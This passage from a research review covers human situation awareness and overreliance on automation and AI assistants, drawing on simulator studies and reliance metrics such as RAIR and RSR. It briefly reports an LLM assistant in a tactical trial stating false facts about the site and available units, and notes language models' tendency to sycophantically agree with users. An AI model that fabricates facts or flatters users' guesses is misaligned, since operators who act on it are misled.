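Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues used SAGAT to directly measure the situation awareness of Chinese and European participants who steered a simulated coastal trading vessel along set routes in the Baltic Sea, by hand or on autopilot, under high or low workload. Autopilot and high workload each significantly reduced awareness. The effects were additive, so the autopilot reduced awareness by about the same amount under either workload.

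This result fits better with a loss of awareness that comes from not steering than with one that comes only from turning to other tasks. If distraction were the whole explanation, the autopilot should have done more harm when participants had more to distract them. However, the autopilot carried out the action itself, which an assistant does not do.

Submarine operators work out where other vessels are using sonar, which detects them by sound. A common display plots a vessel's direction against time, and the operator has to turn a curve on a flat screen into a position in the surrounding sea. For *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality*, Salamon, Nicholls and colleagues (2025) recruited 81 people, nearly all of them presumably new to the task, and analysed the results of 65. Participants stood in a virtual control room, read the plot and pointed towards the vessel. The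 wall then faded so they could see whether they were right.

All participants began without help. During training, half of them also saw the plot as a transparent overlay wrapped around them, so that a vessel's trace appeared in the direction of the vessel itself. The overlay made them markedly faster and more accurate, but when everyone took a final test without it, some turned out to have become dependent on it. Those who had looked at both the overlay and the original plot during training did well with the overlay, and their performance did not suffer when it was removed.

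Participants who depended on the overlay had failed to learn to read the plot. Salamon and colleagues call this dependence over-reliance, but this report does not, because the overlay was never wrong and participants had no reason to reject it. Participants also chose for themselves whether to look at both displays. Those who did may have been more able or more motivated, so telling everyone to look at both might help less than the comparison suggests.

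The overlay only showed the same data in a more convenient form, without diagnosing or recommending anything. That puts it near the bottom of any ranking of automation, yet some people still did worse without it. Limiting an aid to information and diagnosis therefore doesn't guarantee that operators will cope without it. Salamon and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who found problematic reliance on a different aid when people made more complicated decisions from the same type of plot.

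### Twenty-six aircraft accidents and incidents

Those who believe that the lumberjack effect extends beyond the laboratory often point to accidents. In 2019 Gawron documented 26 automation-related accidents and incidents involving aircraft. A later classification of the list attributes out-of-the-loop or awareness problems to 58 per cent of them, which is 15 cases. In 27 per cent the crew were confused about what the automation was doing, and in 36 per cent they had difficulty directing it. Some cases fall into more than one group. (The last figure must contain a small slip, since no whole number of cases out of 26 gives 36 per cent.)

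The list shows that experienced crews, not only students in laboratories, can lose track of what an automated aircraft is doing, with severe consequences.

The list can't show how often this happens, because it includes only flights that had gone wrong and that somebody had already linked to automation. The 58 per cent is the share of those flights with awareness problems. Calculating a rate would require the total number of automated flights, including the many on which crews lost track for a while but landed safely, or on which the automation prevented an accident.

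The list also has no comparison group. If awareness problems contributed to 58 per cent of accidents in manually flown aircraft too, the figure would be no reason to blame automation. The classification may also be circular, because the people who judge a crew's awareness already know how the flight ended.

### What carries over to assistants that advise

The results for autopilots apply least to an assistant that only gives advice, because the reactor operator still moves the valve herself. The results for diagnostic and decision aids are closer to her situation. According to the lumberjack prediction, she should stay more aware of the plant's state if the assistant only reports "probable deposits" than if it also suggests a valve setting. The prediction is reasonable, but the evidence for its effect on situation awareness is the three results that averaged −0.24.

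The type of failure matters more. When the experiments in the meta-analysis measured performance after a breakdown, the automation had stopped completely, so participants could tell that it had failed and had to do the task by hand. An assistant that wrongly attributes a pump failure to deposits keeps running, and its answer sounds the same as its correct ones. The operator has to notice the error before she can recover from it. Tests of manual recovery leave out that step, so they may underestimate how hard recovery is.

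The nuclear experiment is the closest match for cases where the assistant is right and the problem is in the plant. Its crews showed no detectable loss of performance. But awareness can fall while automation is working well, as noted in a 2021 presentation for the National Academies. The plant's performance records would not show this decline, so researchers would have to question operators during ordinary shifts to detect it.

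NASA presentation slides recommend transparency, which means showing operators what the automation is doing and why. The meta-analysis found no sign that better displays reduced the harm, but it included too few experiments to rule out a benefit. For the reactor, a time stamp beside the water pressure would probably be the most useful form of transparency, since it would show the operator that the assistant's reading was a week old.

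## What have experiments with AI assistants found about situation awareness?

Experiments with AI assistants have found faster responses in some tasks and distraction in others, but they provide much less evidence about what operators know. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) notes that most research on AI-assisted decisions concentrates on accuracy and completion time, which are incomplete measures when the situation keeps changing. Several of the experiments below also recorded where people looked or how hard they felt they were working. The experiment most like the reactor example tried to measure situation awareness, but its scores are hard to interpret.

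### A decision aid in a simulated chemical plant

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested an assistant in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The paper reports 47 participants, all graduate students of chemical engineering, although its two groups add up to 48 (23 without the assistant and 25 with it). Both groups had an alarm list and step-by-step procedures on a screen. The only difference was that one group also had a box showing the assistant's suggestions.

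The assistant was not a language model. Its first part was an influence diagram, a model of causes and decisions that experts had built from the physics of the plant. The diagram estimates how probable each fault is, given the current readings, and rates each possible action a by its expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | readings).

The sum runs over the possible faults h, and U(a, h) is the value of taking action a if fault h is present. The assistant suggests the action with the highest total. The assistant's second part, a program that had learned to control the plant by trial and error, supplies the exact valve setting. The box could show the root cause of a problem before any alarm sounded.

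Participants dealt with three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each. In the first, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and they had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a backup that started slowly. In the third, a temperature controller failed and alarms piled up. Nobody could repair this fault from the control room, so participants had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator worked on it.

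On average, the group with the assistant reacted and recovered faster, chose more accurate settings, opened fewer display pages and reported a lower workload. The consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. In the third scenario, the assisted group's accuracy fell and its workload rose, apparently because participants couldn't keep up with the suggestions while so many alarms were sounding.

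Abbas and colleagues treat the assistant's suggestions as optimal for these scenarios. A participant could therefore recover the plant quickly by following them, even if she didn't understand the fault. The experiment didn't include a case like the failing pump, where the assistant gives the wrong cause.

### Why the lower awareness scores are weak evidence

The assisted group scored lower on both measures of situation awareness, SART and a version of SPAM. The paper's abstract lists increased awareness among the results, but its introduction warns of reduced awareness and its results section reports lower awareness in the assisted group. The results section matches the scores, but neither measure gives a fair comparison between the groups.

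Abbas and colleagues print a SART index equal to demand minus supply, whereas the usual score is understanding − (demand − supply). This may be a misprint, because Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the same experiment and give the usual formula. The difference matters because the two scores can move in opposite directions. In the earlier SART example, an assistant that lowered demand raised the operator's usual score from 17 to 22, but demand minus supply would have fallen from −2 to −7. If the researchers used the printed formula, a lower score could mean that the assistant made the work easier.

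The assisted group reported a lower workload, so its ratings of demand probably fell. If the score was calculated with the usual formula, that should have raised it. The score was lower, so understanding or supply must then have fallen by enough to outweigh the change in demand. But supply includes alertness and concentration, and a participant who finds the task easy may rate both low without knowing any less about the plant. Separate averages for the three dimensions would show whether understanding or supply fell.

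SPAM normally relies on response times. In this experiment, researchers instead asked three spoken questions while the scenario ran and scored each answer from 1 to 5. Amazu and colleagues list these questions for the first two scenarios, here in paraphrase:

| Level | Question about the plant | Question about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which of these two alarms needs checking first, and why? | What is the decision support system about? |
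| Comprehension | Why is the low-pressure alarm active, and what do you intend to do? | What was the suggestion about, and was it clear what to do and why? |
| Projection | What will change in the system now, and why? | None |

Only the assisted group answered questions about the assistant, and the list doesn't show whether these replaced questions about the plant or were added to them. Either way, the two groups' scores partly reflect different knowledge. At the reactor, an operator who remembers that the assistant blamed deposits could do well on a question about the suggestion and still know nothing about the pump. An operator who skipped the message and went straight to the pressure reading would do badly on that question.

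The groups also answered questions at different times. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, a companion paper (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), reports that many participants were questioned at around the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes. In the assisted group, the first question came as early as the second minute because the assistant had already made a suggestion. Participants questioned that early had seen less of the fault develop, so they had less information to answer with than those first questioned at six minutes.

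The scores are also uncertain because researchers judged the answers as participants thought aloud, and could hardly avoid knowing who had the assistant. A researcher who expects an assistant to make people passive might give a hesitant answer a 2 instead of a 3. Scoring from transcripts with every mention of the assistant removed would have reduced this risk.

The projection question provides the most promising data because everyone answered the same one. Comparing only those answers would still leave the problem of who scored them, but the comparison would at least concern the same knowledge. Abbas and colleagues average all three scores into a single index, which hides any difference in projection.

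Participants who more often acknowledged the assistant's suggestions had higher SPAM scores. This correlation could appear even if the assistant taught nobody anything about the plant, because acknowledging a suggestion usually involves reading it, and someone who has read it can answer a question about it. The correlation therefore isn't strong evidence that following the assistant improves awareness.

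The statistical tests are also inconclusive. Abbas and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons by dividing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. The resulting threshold of 0.0019 implies about 26 tests. The results they list as significant after this correction are correlations. For example, participants who performed better overall also recovered faster and had fewer alarms. The list contains no difference between the groups in awareness, speed or workload, so the gains in speed and workload also rest on a comparison of averages. With groups of this size and such a strict threshold, a study has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than one standard deviation, so this one could easily have missed a moderate loss of awareness.

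Finally, Abbas and colleagues cite eye and body measurements as signs of reduced awareness. The assisted group had smaller pupils, longer fixations (periods when the eyes rest on one point) and a slower pulse, but higher skin conductance. These measurements follow workload at least as closely as awareness. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 41 participants in what appears to be the same experiment. After adjusting for each person's baseline, they found significantly smaller pupils with the assistant (p = 0.0029), which they interpret as a lower mental load. Differences in heart rate, temperature and skin conductance were not significant.

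The assisted participants may well have understood less, which would fit the lumberjack prediction. But easier work, earlier questions or questions about a different subject could have produced the same scores.

### Attention moves to the assistant's text

*Lessons Learnt* reports, from notes taken during the plant experiment, that several participants didn't notice the assistant's suggestions at first and many preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the assistant only when they realised they had no time to work through a full procedure. Others tried to follow the procedure and the suggestion together, thought the two conflicted and stopped using the assistant. Amazu and colleagues say this confusion harmed performance. The suggestion was mostly a shortened version of the procedure, so these participants spent time comparing two descriptions of the same task instead of watching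 the plant.

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the simulation company CAE and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that measured this drawback in seconds. Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, had to protect a secure site in a simulation. Threats such as intruders, false alarms and environmental hazards appeared on a map. Participants sent a unit, such as a drone, patrol boat or guard, to identify each threat, and then sent whichever units could resolve it.

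The assistant used three of OpenAI's language models. At the start, o1 took about two minutes to write an overall plan that participants didn't see. Whenever the situation changed, o1-mini turned the plan into a suggested next step within about ten seconds. GPT-4o answered typed questions. Each participant did four runs, with and without the assistant, under low demand (five threats, one after another) and high demand (fourteen threats, some at the same time). An eye-tracker recorded how long participants looked at each part of the screen.

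| Average per run | Low demand, no assistant | Low demand, assistant | High demand, no assistant | High demand, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the map | 363 s | 269 s | 386 s | 312 s |
| Time looking at event messages | 113 s | 74 s | 92 s | 65 s |
| Time looking at the assistant | – | 109 s | – | 92 s |
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |

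Participants typed only about one specific question per run, plus about four yes-or-no replies to the assistant's offers of more detail, but they spent roughly a fifth of their time looking at its window. Under high demand, they looked at the map and the event messages for about 102 seconds less than without the assistant, close to the 92 seconds they spent looking at the assistant's text. The reductions for both the map and the messages remained significant after correction at both levels of demand.

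Under low demand, participants could manage this. Under high demand, they investigated a significantly smaller share of the threats with the assistant than without it (corrected p = 0.006), about nine out of fourteen instead of twelve. Price and colleagues conclude that performance was comparable with and without the assistant, which is true of the threats resolved and the response times but not of the threats investigated.

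The missed investigations are the closest this trial comes to a result about awareness. The simulation revealed the details of a threat only when a unit came near it, so participants who sent nobody would normally not know whether the threat was a lost civilian or an armed attacker. But the assistant had access to the scenario files and could, if asked, describe events that nobody had investigated yet, so some participants may have known about threats to which they sent no unit. To find out, the researchers would have had to freeze the simulation and ask participants which threats were active and what each one was.

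The assistant also gave some false information. It placed the site's main entrance on the north side, where the map showed water, and it confirmed that more armed units were available when there was only one. A participant who believed the second claim would have overestimated her resources. Price and colleagues found these errors in the logs but didn't test whether participants believed them.

Ten novices are too few to estimate the size of the effects well, and they were learning the simulation and the assistant on the same day. The task may also have been too simple to need advice, since participants could handle most threats by sending a suitable unit and leaving it there. The assistant had no data on where the units were, so it couldn't identify the closest one. Its interface was a plain text window that participants had to read in full.

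The results apply to the three models tested, which date from 2024. A newer model might respond faster, make up less information and use the map better, but an operator would still have to look away from the map to read a paragraph. A shorter message or a marker on the map would address that problem more directly than a better model would.

### Noticing sooner and looking less

An assistant can also direct attention to the surroundings. In *AI-Driven Assistant for Worker Safety in Future Construction*, Chang, Zhou and Hasanzadeh (2025) had 105 students with construction backgrounds lay bricks in mixed reality, which combines real objects with computer images. Three drones approached during each seven-minute task, one to inspect the work, one to report a design change and one to deliver mortar. In one of the two tasks, an assistant announced by sound and on a display which drone was coming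 and from where. Chang and colleagues don't say which AI model, if any, produced these announcements.

With the assistant, participants first looked at an approaching drone after 7.3 seconds on average, compared with 13.3 seconds without it. They also laid 28 per cent fewer bricks. (The paper gives the rates as 22.2 and 16.1 bricks a minute, which seems impossibly fast for concrete blocks, but an error in the unit wouldn't affect the percentage.) Participants rated the assistant's usefulness at 4.4 out of 5 and said they seldom checked it when it wasn't reporting anything. Chang and colleagues suggest that the drones distracted participants, because workers who know a drone is coming spend more time watching it.

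The six-second gain is good evidence that participants noticed the drones earlier, which is part of perception. It doesn't show whether they understood what a drone was there to do or could predict where it would fly next. The assistant had just told them where to look, so the result partly measures whether they followed its instructions. The experiment also didn't test whether participants became less aware of other hazards while they watched the drones.

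Gaze measures can also underestimate awareness. Some participants heard the announcement and chose not to look up, most often when it was about the inspection drone, which required no action from them. They knew that a drone was coming, which one it was and from which direction, but an eye-tracker would record only that they hadn't looked. Asking them "Which drone is approaching?" would have revealed what they knew.

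*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) found the opposite pattern in a simulated command centre. The study tested 25 students, most of them with military training, who each commanded a mission to protect a convoy with three drones. An eye-tracker followed their gaze on the main map display. If a commander hadn't looked at an important change within three seconds, the display showed a message, changed a colour or flashed a red box. These cues followed fixed rules and involved no AI model, but an AI assistant could use the same method to decide when to interrupt.

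Mission scores were significantly higher with the cues (p = 0.013). The scores combined the convoy's health, the time taken and the reporting of late strikes. Only participants who did the run without cues first showed the improvement, while those who started with the cues scored about the same in both runs. Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues may help people more once they know the task.

Ordinary practice could produce the same pattern. Having done the task once before raises the measured benefit of the cues for participants who had them in the second run and lowers it for participants who had them in the first. If practice and the cues help about equally, participants who had the cues second show a large improvement and those who had them first show none, although the cues help both groups by the same amount. Averaging the two groups' differences between the runs with and without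 cues cancels the effect of practice. The experiment therefore supports a benefit from the cues, but it can't show whether beginners benefit less.

The commanders spent less time looking at the convoy's health bar when they had the cues, about 13 seconds compared with 19. That difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the 16 gaze comparisons in the analysis, so it may be due to chance. Longer and more frequent looks at the important areas were also associated with lower scores. A commander whose convoy is under attack will keep checking its health, so more looking can be a sign of trouble rather than good awareness.

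Most participants (88 per cent) said they hadn't noticed the cues. One who had noticed them reported feeling more secure and aware because of the messages. The researchers didn't ask participants what they knew about the mission while it was running, so the better scores might have come from better awareness or simply from quicker reactions to a flashing box. The cues made no significant difference to how long participants took to make a first decision after an interruption, when they had to catch up on what they had missed.

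### Asking a chat assistant or reading a dashboard

Operators who type questions to a language model may understand a system differently from those who read a display. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches with 134 industrial decision-makers. Each completed three manufacturing tasks of increasing complexity, using either a chat assistant built on a language model or a dashboard of charts and tables.

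Participants reported less workload with the chat assistant and finished the less demanding tasks faster. Both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither interface led to consistently more accurate decisions, and participants didn't prefer the chat assistant as the only basis for later decisions. People who rated themselves as better at working with data didn't reliably benefit more from one interface than the other.

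A likely reason is that a dashboard keeps many values in view at once, while a chat assistant gives them one after another. To compare two production lines in a chat, a participant has to remember the first answer while reading the second, or scroll back to it. This becomes harder as a decision requires more values. Figliè and colleagues therefore recommend combining conversation with a graphical overview and evidence that users can check.

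The experiment didn't measure situation awareness. Doing so would have been difficult because nothing changed while participants worked, so they had nothing to lose track of. In a control room, the dashboard has a further advantage because its readings keep updating, while a chat answer doesn't change after the assistant writes it.

The researchers also asked participants whether they would rely on the interface for later decisions. Their answers are stated intentions, which are closer to trust than to reliance. A chat assistant might still strongly influence what people do under time pressure, even if they say they wouldn't rely on it alone.

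### Does showing the assistant's reasoning help?

A transparent assistant might show the probability of each cause, the reasons for its recommendation, or the data it used, and these can have quite different effects on what the operator knows.

The expected-utility formula makes the difference easy to see. Suppose a system like the one in the formaldehyde plant advises the reactor operator. Opening the valve is worth 10 if deposits are the cause and −20 if the pump is failing. Starting the standby pump is worth −2 if deposits are the cause and 10 if the pump is failing. (All these values are invented.)

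| Pressure reading used | Probability of deposits | Value of opening the valve | Value of starting the standby pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's | 90% | 7 | −0.8 |
| Current | 20% | −14 | 7.6 |

The assistant calculates correctly in both cases, but it recommends opening the valve when it uses last week's pressure reading. If it shows only the recommendation, the operator can't tell how the assistant reached it. If it adds that deposits are 90 per cent likely, she knows more about the assistant but will probably become more confident in the wrong cause. She would realise that something is wrong only if she saw how old the pressure reading was. An explanation can therefore improve her awareness of the assistant while her awareness of the plant stays the same or gets worse.

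Qu and colleagues tested another form of transparency, augmented-reality glasses that showed a robot's plans. The glasses improved only one of six awareness measures, perception of the robot. But the control group saw the same information on a phone, so the experiment compared two ways of showing the plans and didn't test whether showing them improves awareness.

In the formaldehyde plant experiment, participants who found the assistant easier to understand also had higher SPAM scores. Abbas and colleagues take this as a sign that explainability increases awareness. But everyone in the assisted group saw the same kind of suggestion, so the researchers were comparing participants, not displays with different levels of explainability. Participants who were good at the task may have found the suggestions easier to understand and also given better answers. The SPAM questions also asked whether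 the suggestion was clear, which makes some correlation almost inevitable.

Operators may not ask for explanations that are available only on request. The assistant in the CAE trial gave its reasons only when asked, and participants seldom typed a specific question. Under high demand, when an explanation might have stopped someone from acting on a false statement, they had even less time to read one. A time stamp that is always visible takes a fraction of a second to read, and operators can see it without first suspecting a problem.

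### Results by measure

The table includes Qu and colleagues because they used freeze probes, although their glasses displayed information about a robot and gave no advice.

| Measure | Study | Result with the assistant or display | Direction for situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze probes | Qu and colleagues | Better perception of the robot; no improvement on the other five measures | Up for one measure |
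| Spoken questions during the task | Abbas and colleagues | Lower scores, but the groups answered different questions at different times | Unclear |
| SART | Abbas and colleagues | Lower scores, with an uncertain formula | Unclear |
| Time until first look | Chang and colleagues | Drones noticed six seconds sooner; fewer bricks laid | Probably up for drones, unknown for other hazards |
| Time spent looking | Price and colleagues | Less time on the map and messages; fewer threats investigated under high demand | Probably down under high demand |
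| Time spent looking | Jei and colleagues | Higher mission scores; possibly less time on the convoy's health | Unknown |
| Pupil size | Mietkiewicz and colleagues | Smaller pupils, which suggest a lower mental load | Unknown |
| Workload, time and accuracy | Figliè and colleagues | Lower workload and faster work on easier tasks; no consistent gain in accuracy | Unknown |

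## How is overreliance measured from what operators do?

Behavioural measures compare an operator's decision with the assistant's advice and the right answer. Researchers can get most of this data from the software's logs, without stopping the simulation or questioning anyone. The choice of measure matters because the same decisions can look like good teamwork on one measure and serious overreliance on another.

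### Two hundred decisions

Many of these measures come from experiments in which the operator gives an answer, sees the assistant's answer and then gives a final one. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, take this design from research on human advisers. They argue that without a first answer, researchers can't know whether the assistant changed the operator's mind or merely agreed with her.

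In this invented example, operators look at 200 recorded situations from the chemical plant and decide in each one whether the cooling-water pump is failing. They never change an answer that the assistant agrees with.

| Who is right at first | Cases | What the operators do next | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 110 | Keep their answer | 110 |
| Only the assistant | 50 | Switch in 40, hold firm in 10 | 40 |
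| Only the operator | 30 | Switch in 18, hold firm in 12 | 12 |
| Neither | 10 | Keep their answer | 0 |

The operators' first answers are right in 140 cases (70 per cent), the assistant's in 160 (80 per cent), and the final answers in 162 (81 per cent). The assistant has clearly helped, and a study that reported only accuracy would end with that finding.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result | What it cannot show |
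|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the assistant's ÷ all cases | 178/200 = 89% | Whether the assistant changed anyone's mind, or was right |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the assistant's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement | 58/80 = 72.5% | Whether the switches were improvements |
| Weight of advice | Distance the operator moved ÷ distance between her first answer and the advice | 0.725 on average | Whether the advice was right |
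| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Own errors corrected by right advice ÷ own errors that met right advice | 40/50 = 0.80 | What operators do with wrong advice |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Own right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ own right answers that met wrong advice | 12/30 = 0.40 | What operators do with right advice |

The agreement fraction is the least informative of these measures. Of the 178 final answers that match the assistant's, 120 already matched before the operators saw the assistant's answer. An operator and an assistant who are both usually right will agree most of the time, even if the operator never sees the assistant's answers. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats this and similar measures only as measures of agreement.

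The switch fraction leaves out cases where the operator and the assistant agreed from the start, but it counts the 40 switches that corrected an error together with the 18 that created one. Readers also need to check which denominator a study used. Campagner and colleagues define the switch fraction in one place as a share of initial disagreements, and in another apply the name to a share of all recommendations. The operators in the example score 72.5 per cent by the first definition and 29 per cent by the second.

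### Advice about numbers

Weight of advice suits decisions about quantities, such as how far to open a valve. The formula is

weight of advice = |final − initial| / |advice − initial|.

Suppose the operator plans to open the valve to 50 per cent, the assistant recommends 65, and she settles on 62. She has moved 12 of the 15 points towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.8. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had accepted it entirely.

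The vertical bars drop the minus sign, so the weight doesn't show whether an operator moved toward the advice or away from it. If the recommendation annoys her and she moves to 38 instead, the weight is again 12/15, whereas without the bars it would be −0.8. The measure is also unstable when the operator starts close to the recommendation. An operator who begins at 64, hears 65 and settles on 67 gets a weight of 3, and one who begins at 65 has no weight at all because the formula divides by zero.

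For yes-or-no decisions, the weight given to the assistant's advice is 1 if the operator switched to its answer and 0 if she kept her own. It is undefined when the two agreed at first, so its average is the fraction of initial disagreements in which she switched. Campagner and colleagues reverse these values, but their version fits a companion measure, the weight of the operator's own estimate.

Neither version accounts for whether the advice was good. A weight of 0.8 is harmful if 65 per cent is the wrong setting because the pump is failing, but desirable if deposits really are blocking the exchanger.

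### What RAIR and RSR add

*Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed RAIR and RSR to separate good switches from bad ones. When the operators in the example were wrong and the assistant was right, they took its advice four times in five. When they were right and the assistant was wrong, they gave up their right answer in 18 of 30 cases. The 81 per cent accuracy doesn't show this second result because the assistant is right much more often than wrong.

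Another group could also finish with 162 right answers if its members never abandoned a right answer (RSR = 1) but accepted right advice in only 22 of the 50 cases where they needed it (RAIR = 0.44). The original group would benefit most from better ways of spotting the assistant's errors, while this group needs reasons to believe the assistant when it is right.

An operator who always copied the assistant would have been right in 160 cases. The operators looked at the cases and thought for themselves, but got only two more right. With perfect judgement about when to switch, they would have got 190 right.

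RAIR and RSR have to be read together. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad and switches in 72.5 per cent of disagreements has a RAIR of 0.725 and an RSR of 0.275. The two add up to 1 for anyone who switches at the same rate whether the assistant is right or wrong. In the example they add up to 1.2, because the operators switched in 80 per cent of disagreements when the assistant was right and 60 per cent when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

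Schemmer and colleagues instead compare each measure separately with a coin toss, and call an RSR below 0.5 overreliance. By that standard the operators overrely. But someone who switched to the AI's advice 40 per cent of the time, whether it was right or wrong, would have an RSR of 0.6 and not be classed as overreliant, despite having no ability to recognise wrong advice. The sum of the two measures is a better guide to whether operators can tell right advice from wrong, and the separate values show which kind of mistake they make more often.

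A low RSR doesn't prove overreliance as defined here, because it doesn't account for the evidence the operators had. Some errors follow no detectable pattern, and Schemmer and colleagues accept that these will lower the scores. An operator misled by a frozen pressure gauge, for example, may have acted reasonably. RSR identifies the cases to investigate, and somebody then has to check what the displays showed at the time.

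RSR is also the hardest of the measures to estimate precisely. With 30 relevant cases, its standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/30), or about 9 percentage points, even if the answers are independent. If a better assistant were wrong in only 10 of the 200 cases, and the operators were right at first in seven of those, the standard error would rise to about 19 points. The more reliable the assistant, the less researchers can learn from ordinary cases about how people handle its mistakes, which is the main reason experimenters include wrong outputs on purpose.

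### One name for several measures

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreement on what to count as overreliance. Ten studies counted every final answer that followed wrong advice. Ten used RAIR and RSR, which exclude cases where the operator and the assistant agreed at first. Two used a scheme that classifies the assistant's influence as helpful or harmful.

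The 200 decisions show how much this matters. The assistant is wrong in 40 cases.

| What counts as overreliance | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any final answer that matches wrong advice | 28 of 40 wrong recommendations | 70% |
| Giving up a right answer for wrong advice | 18 of 30 right answers that met wrong advice | 60% |
| The same, as a share of all recommendations | 18 of 200 | 9% |

The terminology adds to the problem. The scheme based on good and harm uses the term "beneficial over-reliance" for the 40 cases where an operator dropped a wrong answer for the assistant's right one, while the other two schemes classify those cases as appropriate.

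Definitions of "appropriate reliance" vary even more. Campagner and colleagues list one that divides the right recommendations people agreed with by all right recommendations, which gives 150/160, or 94 per cent. Another divides correct switches by all cases, which gives 40/200, or 20 per cent. Two papers could report these figures from identical data, and a reader would conclude that one assistant had worked far better than the other.

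They also show in real data how agreement can mislead. They applied a set of such measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI system reached 81 per cent, but its influence varied widely. In the study of MRI scans, the odds that a clinician stuck to a wrong answer against right advice were almost seven times the odds that right advice corrected her. That is underreliance, the opposite of what a high agreement rate might lead a manager to worry about. (The same ratio in the invented example is about 0.2.)

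Definitions of overreliance can differ even within one paper. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) say overreliance usually means adopting a wrong output or delegating to a system when one shouldn't. But when they count overreliance in a database of 1,339 AI incidents, they look for people who relied on a system without adequate verification or supervision. An operator who accepts a correct diagnosis without opening a single page meets the second definition but may not meet the first. The second is closer to the definition used here, but it is harder to apply because somebody has to decide what "adequate" means.

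No definition suits every purpose, so studies should publish the counts behind their percentages. Readers can calculate any of these measures from the counts for the four rows of the first table, including how many people switched in each.

### When there is no first answer

To calculate the switch fraction, weight of advice, RAIR or RSR, researchers need to know what the operator thought before she saw the advice. They don't need this for measures based only on agreement, such as the share of wrong recommendations that match her final answers. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided first and saw the advice afterwards. In four, people saw the advice from the start, though some of these experiments also used the decide-first arrangement.

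Asking for a first answer probably changes the behaviour that researchers want to measure. The reactor operator has to check her instruments before writing down a diagnosis, so she may open the cooling-water page that she would have skipped if she had seen the assistant's message first. She may also be less willing to change her diagnosis once she has written down "pump". The review lists cognitive forcing (features that make people think before they accept advice) among the methods that improved reliance, and asking for a first answer seems likely to have a similar effect. If so, RSR would be higher in the experiment than in a control room where the message appears without a first answer being requested.

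Operators in continuous control also seldom state a first answer that a researcher could record. They adjust a valve, watch and adjust it again without announcing a judgement. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, the assistant could identify a cause before any alarm sounded, so it often had an answer before the operator knew there was a problem.

Even if she gives a first answer, the plant keeps changing before she gives her second. Suppose she suspects deposits at 84 °C, reads the assistant's message two minutes later and changes her answer to the pump. The message may have persuaded her, or she may have seen the pressure fall further in the meantime. The measures work so well with recorded situations, like those in the example, because nothing changes between the two answers.

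Diagnosis adds another complication because a fault can have several possible causes. The operator may blame a faulty thermometer, the assistant may blame deposits, and both may be wrong. If she then switches to "deposits", she has followed wrong advice, but neither RAIR nor RSR counts the case. Schemmer and colleagues describe the measures for a simple classification task and assume that when both the person and the assistant are wrong, the advice confirms the person's answer, which is true only of yes-or-no questions. Researchers who offer four possible causes should count switches from one wrong answer to another separately.

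Language models also make overreliance harder to measure because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, their outputs can be partly correct. A reply might give the right temperature, the wrong cause and a sensible precaution. An operator who acts only on the precaution has not relied on the error. Researchers can handle this by scoring each checkable statement and each action instead of the whole reply.

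They also warn that language models tend to agree with their users. If the operator types "I think it's deposits, what do you think?", the assistant may simply agree. The case then looks like initial agreement, so RAIR and RSR exclude it, although the assistant might have named the pump in answer to an open question. Researchers who use a chat assistant should therefore record the operator's first answer somewhere the assistant can't read it.

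### Wrong actions and missed faults

Researchers can avoid the first answer altogether by looking at what happens when the assistant fails. A commission error is acting on false advice, such as opening the valve because the assistant named deposits. An omission error is missing a problem because the assistant didn't report it. Parasuraman and Manzey connect both with automation bias. The rates are simple:

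commission rate = false recommendations acted on / false recommendations given

omission rate = unreported faults that the operator missed / faults the assistant failed to report.

Both rates need a comparison with people who had no assistant. In the 200 decisions, operators' final answers match the assistant's in 28 of the 40 cases where it is wrong, so the commission rate is 70 per cent. But they would have got ten of those 40 (25 per cent) wrong by themselves, so the assistant accounts for the other 45 percentage points. Researchers who didn't collect first answers can estimate the same difference by giving the cases to a separate unaided group, but they can't tell which decisions the assistant changed.

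To count omissions, researchers also have to set a deadline for noticing the fault. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and analysed the results of 23. An aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, but it did not respond to two of the 14 faults. The researchers counted an omission if a participant had not signalled that they knew of the fault by the time a reading left its target range. At the reactor, the deadline might be the moment when the temperature reaches 90 °C. A later deadline would give people more time and so lower the omission rate.

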